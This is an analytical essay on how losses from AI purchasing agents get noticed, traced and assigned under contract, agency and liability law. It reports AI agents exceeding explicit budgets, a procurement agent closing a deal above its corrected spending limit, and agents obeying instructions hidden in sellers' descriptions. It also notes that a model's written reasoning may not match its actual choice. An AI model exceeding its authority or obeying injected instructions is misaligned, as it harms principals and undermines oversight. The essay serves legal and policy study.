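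Agents could intensify this competition. Suppose one marketplace has a four-hour clearance period and another makes every sale final immediately. Sellers prefer the second because they can ship without worrying about cancellations, and they offer the same paper there for 1% less. An agent told to find the lowest price will send all 600 orders an hour to the faster marketplace. This saves its principal $300 an hour, and nobody notices the missing clearance period until something goes wrong. Even if the buyer could recover nothing afterwards, the clearance period would pay for itself only if the four-hour fault, with $6,000 of bad orders, occurred about once every 20 hours of trading. The longer weekend fault, with $96,000 of bad orders, would have to occur only once every 320 hours, or about every two weeks of continuous trading.

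The buyer might therefore be right to choose the faster marketplace for cheap, routine goods and insist on a clearance period only for large or unusual orders. A regulator could also require the same delay everywhere, as the SEC did with circuit breakers for individual stocks, but it would need authority over every marketplace agents can reach. Sometimes a third party can remove the conflict. People who do not want to wait a week to withdraw money from an optimistic rollup can pay a small fee to a company that advances it within minutes. The company can check the results itself and bears the risk until the waiting period ends. A financier could similarly pay sellers immediately and collect from the buyer after the clearance period, although it would charge more for buyers whose agents often make mistakes.

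## Noticing a dispute and reconstructing what happened

Some losses are so hard to find that even a long clearance period would end before anyone objected. Suppose the buyer's agent pays $51 per order for cartons of paper that a better negotiator would have bought for $50. At 600 orders an hour, the company loses $600 an hour, or $1.2 million over 250 eight-hour working days. But if a reviewer costs $30 an hour, a two-minute check costs $1, as much as the loss it might find. Even a reviewer who checked every order might miss the loss, because each order would show the right paper at a believable price.

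Losses can also go undisputed because they are spread thinly across many people. If a seller's agent overcharges 100,000 households by a dollar each, the seller gains $100,000, but no household has much reason to complain.

Public reports of AI failures give little indication of how common such losses are. The main incident databases collect harms only after they become public, as Reid and colleagues point out, and companies worried about their reputation tend not to disclose the subtle failures they discover internally. Experiments are more informative, because researchers can see both sides of a deal and test what a different agent would have achieved.

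### Agents that bargain badly

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents negotiate the prices of real electronic devices, vehicles and properties. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. Nine models played both roles against one another and against themselves. They negotiated over 50 products at five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

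Some agents broke explicit instructions to stay within budget. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, overspent in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the other seven models stayed below 5%. When the budget was generous, some agents paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller's agent, when asked, how much they could spend. Agents also bargained less when they had more money, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest.

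Zhu and colleagues then compared 39 deals that several pairs of models had all completed. Weaker buyers' agents paid 1% to 2% more than a strong one did against the same strong seller's agent. Weaker sellers' agents accepted 7% to 14% less from a strong buyer's agent than a strong seller's agent did. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties could account for most of these differences.

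*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's simulated market, added competition between sellers. Up to 100 customers and 300 businesses each had an agent. If a customer wanted a certain dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating, for example, the customer's agent had to search for businesses, ask them about prices and seating, and pay for one of their offers.

Agents accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of business, and they rarely accepted the third. A restaurant in such a market gains more from answering quickly than from cooking better or charging less. When agents saw 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total benefit (the value of what they received minus the price) fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

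Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat by inventing awards and reviews, or by hiding instructions to customers' agents in their business descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

Neither experiment had human principals, so neither could test whether people would notice. A customer would probably be content with a meal that matched the request, without knowing that a cheaper offer had arrived a moment too late. The restaurant that made the cheaper offer would know only that it had lost the order. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well make fewer crude mistakes, such as exceeding a budget. But price differences could persist as long as some people have better agents than others.

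Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real people and their belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a $100 budget. Claude agents then negotiated for them on the company's messaging platform without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

That was one of four markets that Anthropic ran in parallel. In two of them, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more than Haiku on average and saved buyers $2.45, which is substantial when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for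 $38.

The employees did not notice. They rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. The survey showed them their results from all four markets, which ordinary customers would not see. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three.

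Employees trading cheap household goods may have cared more about what they got than about a few dollars, so a purchasing manager might be more alert to price. But a manager would normally see only one result. The employees could easily spot a different kind of mistake, as when an agent bought one of them a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

The three experiments suggest that the chance of noticing a loss depends on what somebody would have to compare.

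| What went wrong | What would reveal it | Who has that information |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeded its budget | The order and the budget | The principal |
| The agent paid more than the retail price | The order and the published price | Anyone who looks |
| The agent bought a duplicate snowboard | What the principal already owns | The principal |
| The agent took the first offer | Other sellers' offers | Those sellers, and perhaps the marketplace |
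| A weaker agent got a worse price | Prices in similar deals | The marketplace |

### Finding faults before anyone complains

Software can make many of these comparisons without waiting for a complaint. The earliest it can do so is just before the agents commit, when each can restate the terms on a standard form. The check works best if the agents fill in their forms separately. Suppose the buyer's agent enters 50 cartons, to arrive by Friday, and the seller's agent enters 50 pallets, to leave the warehouse by Friday. A program compares the forms, finds mismatched units and dates, and blocks the deal. The comparison takes only a fraction of a second, so it can keep up with the agents. Reid and colleagues also recommend that marketplaces define terms such as "delivery" in advance, because two agents can use the same word for different things.

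Two matching forms show only that the agents agree. If the buyer's agent misread the pack size and asked for 5,000 cartons instead of 50, both forms will contain 5,000, so the buyer's software also has to compare the form with the original request. Comparing the two forms is also useless if one agent copies the other's.

After a deal, software can compare the buyer's and seller's records. Suppose a faulty connection makes the buyer's agent send 2% of its orders twice without recording the repeats. In an hour, the buyer records 600 orders and its sellers record 612. Each company's records look normal on their own, but a matching program would list the 12 orders that only the sellers have. If the program ran every 15 minutes, it would find the first three duplicates, worth $150, probably before any of the extra paper had left a warehouse. Both sides need to use the same reference number for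 an order. Otherwise, the program has to match orders by product, price and time, which is difficult when the buyer places ten similar orders a minute.

Matching does not help a buyer who pays a dollar too much, because both sides have recorded the same price. Somebody has to compare the price with those in other deals. Suppose the price of a carton varies from deal to deal with a standard deviation of $5, and the market's average price is known. The typical random error in the average of *n* purchases is then

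5 / √*n* dollars

After 100 purchases, the error is 50 cents, so an average that is $1 too high looks suspicious. After 400 purchases, the error is 25 cents, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. The buyer with 600 orders an hour makes 400 purchases in 40 minutes, so the volume that overwhelms its reviewers also makes this kind of fault easier to detect. A household that buys one carton a month would need 33 years, but 400 such households could detect the fault within a month by pooling their prices.

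Anthropic estimated the gap between its models in much the same way, using 161 items that had sold at least twice across the four markets. An ordinary marketplace can make similar comparisons without running four versions of itself, because it sees thousands of sales of identical products. Reid and colleagues recommend that participants in a shared marketplace build this kind of monitoring together, since a company can see everything its own agents do and still miss a wider pattern they are part of. A marketplace might discover, for example, that one seller's agent charges more to buyers whose agents reveal their budgets.

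Companies may not want to share their prices, especially with competitors. Banks have partly solved a similar problem. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the network banks use to exchange payment messages, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. It also matters who does the monitoring, because a marketplace that earns a commission on every sale has little reason to tell buyers they are paying too much.

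### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Once somebody notices a problem, investigators may need records from every company involved. US regulators took months to publish their full explanation of the 2010 Flash Crash, which lasted about half an hour. The experience helped lead to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database that, according to XBRL's *SEC opens broad review of the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), tracks orders and trades across the US share and options markets. Brokers and exchanges report when they receive, change, route, cancel or execute an order, so an investigator can follow it from one firm to the next. The database does not cover futures, so it would omit the sale of E-Mini futures that set off the worst of the crash.

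Investigators depend on firms' clocks to put events from different firms in order. In the busiest 14 seconds of the E-Mini market's fall, traders exchanged about 1,900 contracts a second. If one firm's clock had been 50 milliseconds fast and another's 50 milliseconds slow, some 190 contracts could have changed hands in that 100-millisecond difference. Investigators could not have told from the recorded times alone which firm acted first.

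The SEC proposes letting a firm's clock differ from federal time standards by at most 50 milliseconds, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The limit would be one second for clocks that firms use only for orders handled by hand and for reports on how they divide trades among accounts. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years.

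The buyer's orders are six seconds apart on average, so it rarely needs such precise clocks. But a few seconds can matter when a principal changes its instructions. Suppose the company lowers its agent's spending limit at 2:00 p.m., and the seller records the agent accepting a deal above the new limit three seconds later. The agent appears to have exceeded its authority, but if the seller's clock is ten seconds fast, the agent accepted the deal before the limit changed.

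A central record of investors' trades also raises concerns about privacy and security, since it would be useful to thieves as well as investigators. When SEC (2026) reopened the whole design for comment in April, it listed civil liberties, privacy, confidentiality and cybersecurity among the concerns. Cost is another concern, and in March the SEC had approved savings after what its chair called "a decade of increasing costs". The industry has also argued over who should pay. After a federal appeals court issued an opinion on the subject in July 2025, the system's operators proposed to bar exchanges from creating new fees to pass on their share, according to PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Overhaul Costs for Trade Audit Trail*.

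In November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the 2012 rule that created the audit trail and to run the database itself, taking over from the 29 exchanges and associations now responsible for it. Congress would fund the database instead of the industry. Firms would report substantially the same data directly to the SEC or a contractor, so the proposal would change who owns and pays for the database more than what investigators can find in it. Legis1 reports that Nasdaq, the trading firm Citadel and the securities industry's main trade association had all supported public funding. The SEC is accepting comments until 25 January 2027.

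### Three ways to lose the cause

Good records do not always settle what caused an event. People still disagree about the cause of the Flash Crash, for example. Reid and colleagues give three reasons investigators may be unable to trace an outcome to a particular agent.

The record may be incomplete. A company's "buying agent" may be separate agents for reading catalogues, negotiating and placing orders, and each may keep only its own part of the history. If they all use the same login, a log of 2,400 orders will not show which one introduced the wrong grade of paper. The company can prevent most of this by giving every running copy of an agent its own identifier and logging each handoff between agents. Each identifier must also be traceable to a responsible person. The company loses that link if several people's agents share an account, or if one agent works for several people and nobody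 records whose task it was doing.

Investigators may also be unable to tell which step was decisive, even with a complete record. In the AI Village experiment, one agent first invented the contact list, but the other agents might have given up much sooner without the empty file that seemed to confirm it. Investigators could replay the events with one step changed, but AI agents do not act the same way every time, so a single replay proves little. If a failure recurs in 30% of replays with the original step and 10% without it, investigators would need about 60 replays of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company can replay its own agents, but it needs a counterparty's help to replay the counterparty's agent.

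Some harms can't be traced to a single decisive step. Reid and colleagues give the example of consumers' agents that shop for energy or insurance. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and many agents switch to it at once. The supplier raises its price in response to the sudden demand, so the agents all leave for the next cheapest supplier, which does the same. Every agent followed its instructions and every supplier reacted sensibly, but their combined behaviour made the market unstable, so investigators would not find a culprit even with more detailed logs.

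Reid and colleagues suggest that companies assign responsibility in advance to specific roles, such as a system's owner, so that a remedy does not depend on finding one agent at fault. This works for all three problems, although a court may later divide the loss differently. A company can also test its records before it needs them by having reviewers try to reconstruct a sample of completed transactions, then measuring how long they take and which handoffs they miss.

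### Signed logs from several companies

When companies are in a dispute with each other, each has only part of the record and a motive to alter it in its own favor. Reid and colleagues propose that each company sign the log of its own agents' actions, and that a shared identity system link each signature to a company. A signature is a code attached to a record that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify.

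One way to join the logs uses digital fingerprints, short codes that software calculates from a text. Changing even one character of the text produces a different fingerprint. A purchase could work like this:

1. The buyer's agent sends a signed offer with a reference number, and the buyer logs the offer and its fingerprint.
2. The seller's agent logs the offer and replies with a signed acceptance that includes the offer's fingerprint.
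3. Every few minutes, each company signs a list of the fingerprints of its latest log entries and sends the list to the marketplace.
4. If a dispute arises, both companies hand over their entries for that order. Software pairs them by reference number and checks them against the fingerprints that the marketplace already holds.

If the seller changes the price in its log after a dispute begins, the entry no longer matches the earlier fingerprint. Fingerprints also show part of the order of events without accurate clocks, because an acceptance that contains the offer's fingerprint must have come after the offer. The marketplace receives only fingerprints until a dispute arises, so it does not have to collect everyone's transactions in one place, as the Consolidated Audit Trail does. Each company still has to keep its own entries, because a fingerprint cannot replace a missing record. If a seller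 deletes its logs after 30 days and a customer complains after 60, the fingerprints will show only that the seller once had a record.

This would help the buyer that has to find 120 bad orders among 2,400. The buyer could request the entries by reference number and sort them with software, instead of writing to hundreds of sellers and reconciling their different records. Somebody would still have to specify what counts as a bad order.

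Reid and colleagues explain that a signature shows only that a company has committed itself to a record's accuracy, not that the record is true. If a seller signs a statement that it shipped 50 cartons and 40 arrive, the signature proves only that the seller made the statement. The buyer's signed receipt for 40 makes the disagreement clear, but the companies may need a third record, such as the carrier's note of the weight, to resolve it.

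A signature also does not prove that the log is complete. If the seller leaves out a message that the buyer's agent received, the buyer's log will show the gap. But no other company has a record of what happened inside the seller's systems, such as an instruction to raise prices for buyers with large budgets. The agents' own explanations are not a reliable substitute, even when signed, because a model's written reasoning does not always match what determined its choice.

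Someone can also steal a key and sign in another company's name, and a genuine signature from a buyer's agent does not show that its principal authorised the purchase. Payment companies have developed signed mandates to record that authorisation. All these methods depend on knowing who owns each key. A marketplace can check ownership when a company joins, but on the open internet anyone can create a key, so an investigator may have a valid signature and no company to hold responsible.

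## Contracts made by machines and liability for their losses

Even when an order can be traced to a company, the company may not have to honour it. A buyer whose agent ordered 5,000 cartons of paper instead of 50 may argue that it never agreed to the deal, and the seller will answer that the buyer chose to let software place its orders. If the order stands, there is still the question of who bears the loss. Courts can take months over both questions without increasing the potential loss. The difficulty with speed is instead that many legal rules depend on what a person knew or intended at the moment of agreement, and two programs can close a deal before anyone involved knows about it.

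### When an agent's deal binds its principal

Lawyers have long dealt with this problem for human representatives. A representative has actual authority to do what the principal has permitted, expressly or by implication, and apparent authority to do what the principal has led the other side to reasonably believe is permitted. Suppose a law firm privately tells its office manager to spend no more than $500 at a time, but has paid for her larger orders from a wholesaler for years. If she places a $900 order with that wholesaler, she exceeds her actual authority, but the order still binds the firm because the wholesaler had good reason to think she could place it.

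AI agents fit this scheme only by analogy. Better Markets, a US advocacy group, cites the law professor Deborah DeMott, who argues that an AI system lacks the capacity to be an agent in the common-law sense. Courts have mostly treated such systems as tools of the companies that use them. Air Canada argued that it didn't have to honour its chatbot's mistaken offer because the chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions", and lost. Treating AI systems as tools can be harsher on a company than agency law, since the company can deny that an employee had authority but can hardly deny that its own software did.

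In the United States, section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. Every state except New York has adopted the act. Its drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions, but in their official comments they anticipated software that learns from experience and left courts room to adapt.

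Section 10, on errors, gives companies that trade through agents little help. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's program, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, can escape the deal if the program offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must also report the error promptly, return any goods and not have benefited from them. This protection covers only individuals, so it does not apply when both sides are programs. A separate rule applies if the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. If only the buyer follows the procedure, the buyer can avoid the effect of an error that the seller would have caught by following it too. Two companies could therefore give legal force to an automatic comparison of their order forms by writing it into their contract. Otherwise they have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

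In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. Like the US Act, it prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed it. It expressly covers systems that can produce different outputs from the same input, as AI models often do. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the law attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL's official guide (2025) suggests that courts consider who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. The user need not have known about the action, and a surprising result alone does not prevent attribution.

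Countries can soften this with Article 8, an optional rule on unexpected actions. The other side cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose the buyer's agent orders 5,000 cartons from a seller that has supplied 50 a week for two years. That seller should probably have realised something was wrong. A seller that had never dealt with the buyer might reasonably assume the buyer was a large company.

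The buyer must also show that it could not have expected the error, which may become harder as agents' failures become familiar. *Law at the Speed of AI*, discussing liability for harm, argues that deployers ought to know agents can exceed their instructions, because such incidents have been published. A seller could make the same argument about the 5,000 cartons. The buyer could reply that, according to UNCITRAL's guide, the court should consider the particular action and its circumstances, not whether agents sometimes fail.

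Companies can also settle these questions in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft standard terms for this purpose, although the European Law Institute had not approved the May version.

### Authority withdrawn too late

In the procurement example from Reid and colleagues, a company corrected its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent still closed the deal above the new limit. Suppose the price was $18,000, which the agent no longer had permission to pay. Under US agency law, apparent authority lasts until the other side can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorized. If the company had shown the seller a mandate for $20,000 and never mentioned the change, a court applying the same principle to software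 would probably enforce the deal. The result would be different if the seller had received notice of the lower limit before the agents agreed. Article 8 would probably not help the company either, because the company had set the $20,000 limit and the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake.

Under the US Act, such an electronic notice can count as received once it enters the system the seller uses for such notices, in a form the system can process, even if no one knows it has arrived. A company could therefore withdraw authority within seconds if sellers' software checked for withdrawals. A marketplace could keep a live register of mandates and require each seller's agent to check it just before accepting an order. If sellers checked only once an hour, the buyer with 600 orders an hour might have to honour another $30,000 of orders after withdrawing its agent's authority.

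The open internet has no such register, and the buyer may not know which sellers have seen the old mandate. The buyer could issue mandates that expire after ten minutes and renew them automatically. Then, even if the buyer notified no one, an agent that lost its authority could bind the buyer to at most about 100 more orders, worth $5,000.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is a leading decision on mistakes in contracts between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making orders, the standing offers that give other traders someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed these orders, so the program could no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped making new offers to trade ether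 for bitcoin. The existing offers dwindled over the next six days.

B2C2, a trading firm, based its own prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the software could keep running if there were too few orders. By 19 April so few offers were left that the exchange's software treated two traders who had borrowed ether as unable to cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. The two traders paid about 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin.

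Boonen saw the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine at 6:15 about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took back the bitcoin, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms of use described completed orders as irreversible. Quoine had also warned on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court held that this warning was not part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to argue that the trades were invalid because of a mistake.

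In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably.

Four of the five judges found for B2C2. They held that the two traders had been wrong about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract, since both programs had worked as designed. The majority also considered what B2C2 knew, in case there had been a relevant mistake. Because its software was deterministic and no person had taken part in the trades, they looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. Quoine would have had to show that Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and that he meant to exploit this. The trial judge had found that he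 mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority also noted that the parties had chosen to trade by algorithm without bargaining for a right to review the results.

Lord Mance, who dissented, thought the majority's test was unrealistic because it required a programmer to foresee the particular error or believe that every possible trade at that price must be a mistake. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, so Boonen could see that nothing in the wider market explained the price, and his email shows that he recognised a breakdown almost at once. Lord Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords" and would have let Quoine reverse the trades.

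Lord Mance's approach seems fairer on these facts, but it makes the outcome harder to predict. B2C2's software had already resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine exchanges before the reversal. Nobody argued that these sales should prevent the reversal, and Lord Mance would have taken innocent buyers' interests into account. But the faster agents resell, the more often a court following his approach would have to decide whether someone else had already relied on a mistaken trade. The majority's rule usually avoids that inquiry by letting the programs' trades and the resulting losses stand. An exchange that wants a different result can put a clear cancellation rule in its contract, which Quoine failed to do.

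### When an AI model chooses the price

Boonen had at least chosen the number 10 himself. The law firm Kingsley Napley noted after the first ruling that the case might have been much harder if the computer had set its own price limits. Suppose a seller's agent lists paper at $5 a carton instead of $50, and the buyer's agent, instructed to buy paper cheaply, immediately orders 1,000 cartons. The company that trained the model doesn't know about the purchase, and the purchasing manager who wrote the instructions wasn't thinking about sellers' mistakes, so neither meets the majority's test. The seller could lose even if the buyer's agent's log contained a remark that the price looked like an error, although the same remark in a human buyer's notebook would be strong evidence that the buyer knew of the mistake.

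The majority's rule is somewhat flexible because it also counts what the programmer or the person running the software learns before the deal. If the manager discovers that the agent keeps exploiting pricing errors and leaves it running for that reason, the company may lose the next case. However, a manager who never reads the logs never learns this. Singapore's courts treat deliberate blindness to the obvious as actual knowledge, but a company with too many orders to read can plausibly say its ignorance is not deliberate.

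A court could instead attribute to the company whatever its agent wrote in the log, but an agent's written reasoning is unreliable evidence, and companies could respond by configuring their agents not to record such remarks. Lord Mance's test largely avoids these problems, because a judge can compare $5 with the market price and ask what a reasonable buyer would have concluded. Article 8 of the model law similarly refers to what the other side should have known. UNCITRAL's drafters also considered a rule for inferring a person's state of mind from a system's design and the circumstances of its use, but they left that question to judges.

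Article 8 might have helped Quoine, because a reasonable trader would have realised that nobody expected to pay 250 times the market price. But the article applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, and B2C2 would have pointed to the clause that made trades irreversible.

### Deceiving a bot

Unlike Boonen, who had not set out to trick anyone, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno were accused of tricking other traders' bots, and in 2025 a New York jury had to decide whether they had committed fraud. On the Ethereum blockchain, people can see many trades before they are final. Some traders run bots that spot a large purchase, buy the same asset just before it and sell just after it at a higher price. Prosecutors alleged that in April 2023 the brothers used planned purchases as bait, and that the bots spent about $25 million on rarely traded tokens to resell at a profit.

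The brothers also ran validators, the computers that add batches of transactions to the blockchain. According to the prosecutors, they used a false signature to see the contents of a batch early, then replaced the purchases they had used as bait with sales of their own. The bots ended up with nearly worthless tokens. The alleged exploit took 12 seconds, according to Unchained's *Mistrial Declared After MEV Brothers Accused of $25 Million Exploit*. A victim whose bots proposed more than 10,000 transactions a day testified that he went to bed with $14 million and woke up with nothing (Insurance Journal, 2025).

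Prosecutors called this a "bait and switch" by people who had posed as legitimate validators. The defence said the brothers had only exploited the system as designed, and compared the trades to stealing a base in baseball. The jury could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025, according to the legal website FindLaw. Days later, prosecutors asked for a new trial as early as February 2026, Bloomberg Government reported in *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025). The mistrial set no precedent on whether such conduct is fraud.

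Commerce between agents will produce similar cases. If a seller misleads a buyer's agent by hiding instructions in a product description, the agent's principal loses the money, and it would be odd if the seller escaped liability because no person had read the text. But negotiators constantly test each other for weaknesses, and a court needs a way to tell deception from hard bargaining. This is somewhat easier in a civil case, where a claimant generally needs to show only that its account is more likely true than not. A marketplace could make it easier still by banning hidden instructions and false signatures in its rules. The buyer would then have to prove only that the seller broke a rule, not that a machine can legally be defrauded.

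### Negligence, defective products and strict liability

If a contract stands, the party whose agent made a bad bargain usually bears the loss, unless somebody else is legally responsible for the fault. A party that fails to deliver or pay generally owes damages even if it took care, and UNCITRAL's model law does not allow it to use automation as an excuse. People who are not parties to the contract need another legal basis for a claim. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that US courts cannot order software to pay damages, so a user, developer or platform has to pay.

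In a negligence claim, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, did not take reasonable care and caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Courts often compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In a well-known US formula, leaving out a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of that harm.

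Suppose a seller's agent runs unattended for 64 hours over a weekend, and a fault would cost customers $96,000. Paying someone $30 an hour to watch the agent would cost $1,920. If the watcher could prevent the whole loss, this would be worthwhile when the chance of a fault was above 2% per weekend. If the agent acted too fast to follow, the watcher would prevent nothing, and the seller would not be careless for leaving it unwatched. The seller might still have been careless to run the agent without an automatic limit, or to use it at all. When review is impossible, the duty of care applies mainly to decisions made before launch. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly argues that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, so a company cannot use it as a defence.

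English and US courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not result from injury or property damage. There are exceptions, such as for some careless statements, but many people who lose money because of somebody else's AI agent would have no claim in negligence.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive has a similar gap. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defect even if they took reasonable care. Courts can order them to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data. The directive excludes property and data used professionally. A company whose agent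 orders the wrong paper cannot claim under it, and neither can a consumer whose agent merely overpays. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove.

Legislators could instead impose strict liability, so that a company pays for harm its agent causes whether or not it was careless. Victims would not have to discover what went wrong inside a model, and companies would have a reason to consider every precaution, including using agents less. Better Markets expects US courts to reach something close to this rule, especially after a major failure. But the rule would not determine how much damage each agent caused if, for example, many consumers' agents destabilised an energy market by switching suppliers at the same time. A court could make the companies behind the agents jointly liable, so that a victim could recover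 everything from any one of them, but a small company might then have to pay for harm that came mostly from larger ones.

*Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability could discourage the use of agents if companies have no practical way to manage and insure the risk. Insurance works best when losses are independent. If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $250,000, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $2.5 million in total. It can charge each company $2,500 plus an amount for its own costs and profit. But if all 1,000 companies use the same model, a single fault could cause them all to lose $250,000 in the same weekend, and the insurer would owe $250 million.

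Insurers could still improve safety without reviewing any transactions. They could refuse cover, or charge more for it, unless a company enforces a spending limit outside the model and tests it regularly. A hard limit also caps how large a claim can be, which gives insurers a reason to insist on one.

### Deterrence without review

Liability could prevent harm even when nobody can follow what an agent does. A company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to test the agent, limit it or not use it, and outsiders do not have to monitor anything. How strong that reason is depends on several factors:

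expected payment = harm × chance of tracing it × chance of a successful claim × share the defendant can pay

The following numbers are only illustrative, but they show how quickly the incentive can disappear. Each case involves $100,000 of harm.

| Case | Chance of tracing | Chance of a successful claim | Share the defendant can pay | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large deal between established companies | 95% | 80% | 100% | $76,000 |
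| A $1 overcharge to 100,000 households | 80% | 5% | 100% | $4,000 |
| An agent on the open internet with no known owner | 10% | 50% | 20% | $1,000 |

Tracing a loss is often easier for a lawsuit than for an engineering investigation, because the claimant may need to identify only the responsible company, not the step that failed. But some agents may have no company behind them. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They suggest borrowing from maritime law, under which a claimant can sue a ship itself when its owner is out of reach, and a court can seize and sell the ship to pay the claim. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or shut down its software. But a ship eventually has to enter a port, while software can run as copies in several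 countries and move its money within seconds. The idea is more promising if a hosting company or wallet provider within the court's reach controls the agent's servers or money.

A defendant also has to be able to pay. A company with $10,000 in assets has no more to lose from a $1 million judgment than from one for $10,000. A large company can exploit this by running a risky agent through a subsidiary with few assets. Regulated businesses can run out of money too. The Korea Exchange recovered only about 8% of what the courts said the broker HanMag owed it. Compulsory insurance would help, as would a deposit that the company forfeits if its agent breaks the rules.

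Finally, someone has to think the claim is worth bringing. It made sense for B2C2 to spend almost three years suing over 3,092 bitcoin, but it would not make sense for a buyer to hire a lawyer over a $50 order. Group claims can make small losses worth pursuing. Better Markets describes a lawsuit by families who allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used an AI model that it knew had a 90% error rate to wrongly deny care to elderly patients. They also allege that the company counted on patients being unable to appeal. The judge allowed the lawsuit to continue and required UnitedHealth to disclose the algorithm as evidence. But those families knew that the insurer had refused care, and the stakes were high, whereas households that each pay a dollar too much may never find out.

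Higher damages could compensate for missed claims. If only one harm in ten led to a payment, damages of ten times the harm would restore the full incentive to prevent harm. But fewer defendants could afford damages that high, and the threat would still not deter a company with no assets to lose.

The deterrence argument also assumes that a company responds sensibly to risks it knows it will bear. Knight Capital's faulty router cost the firm more than $460 million of its own money without anyone having to sue, and the prospect of such a loss had not persuaded it to enforce its own $2 million limit. Liability to others seems unlikely to have given it a stronger reason. Liability is more useful when a company would otherwise gain from harming somebody else, as a seller does when its agent overcharges customers, because it gives the company an incentive to prevent the harm that it did not have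 before.

### Whether existing law is enough

Lavy, Munden and colleagues make a detailed case for relying on existing law in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on unintended harm from AI. They drafted it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led initiative. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises the main conclusion, that established rules, such as those on contract, negligence and misrepresentation, can largely deal with such harm without a special regime for AI. The statement also stresses that the common law has often accommodated disruptive technology (quoted in Enyo Law, *Liability in the Age of AI*, 2026). It is not legally binding (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), but courts may find it persuasive.

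Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) lists some of the more specific findings. A business cannot avoid responsibility for false information just because a chatbot produced it. Professionals may be liable for using AI carelessly or for not using it when a competent colleague would have. Developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harm that they could not foresee.

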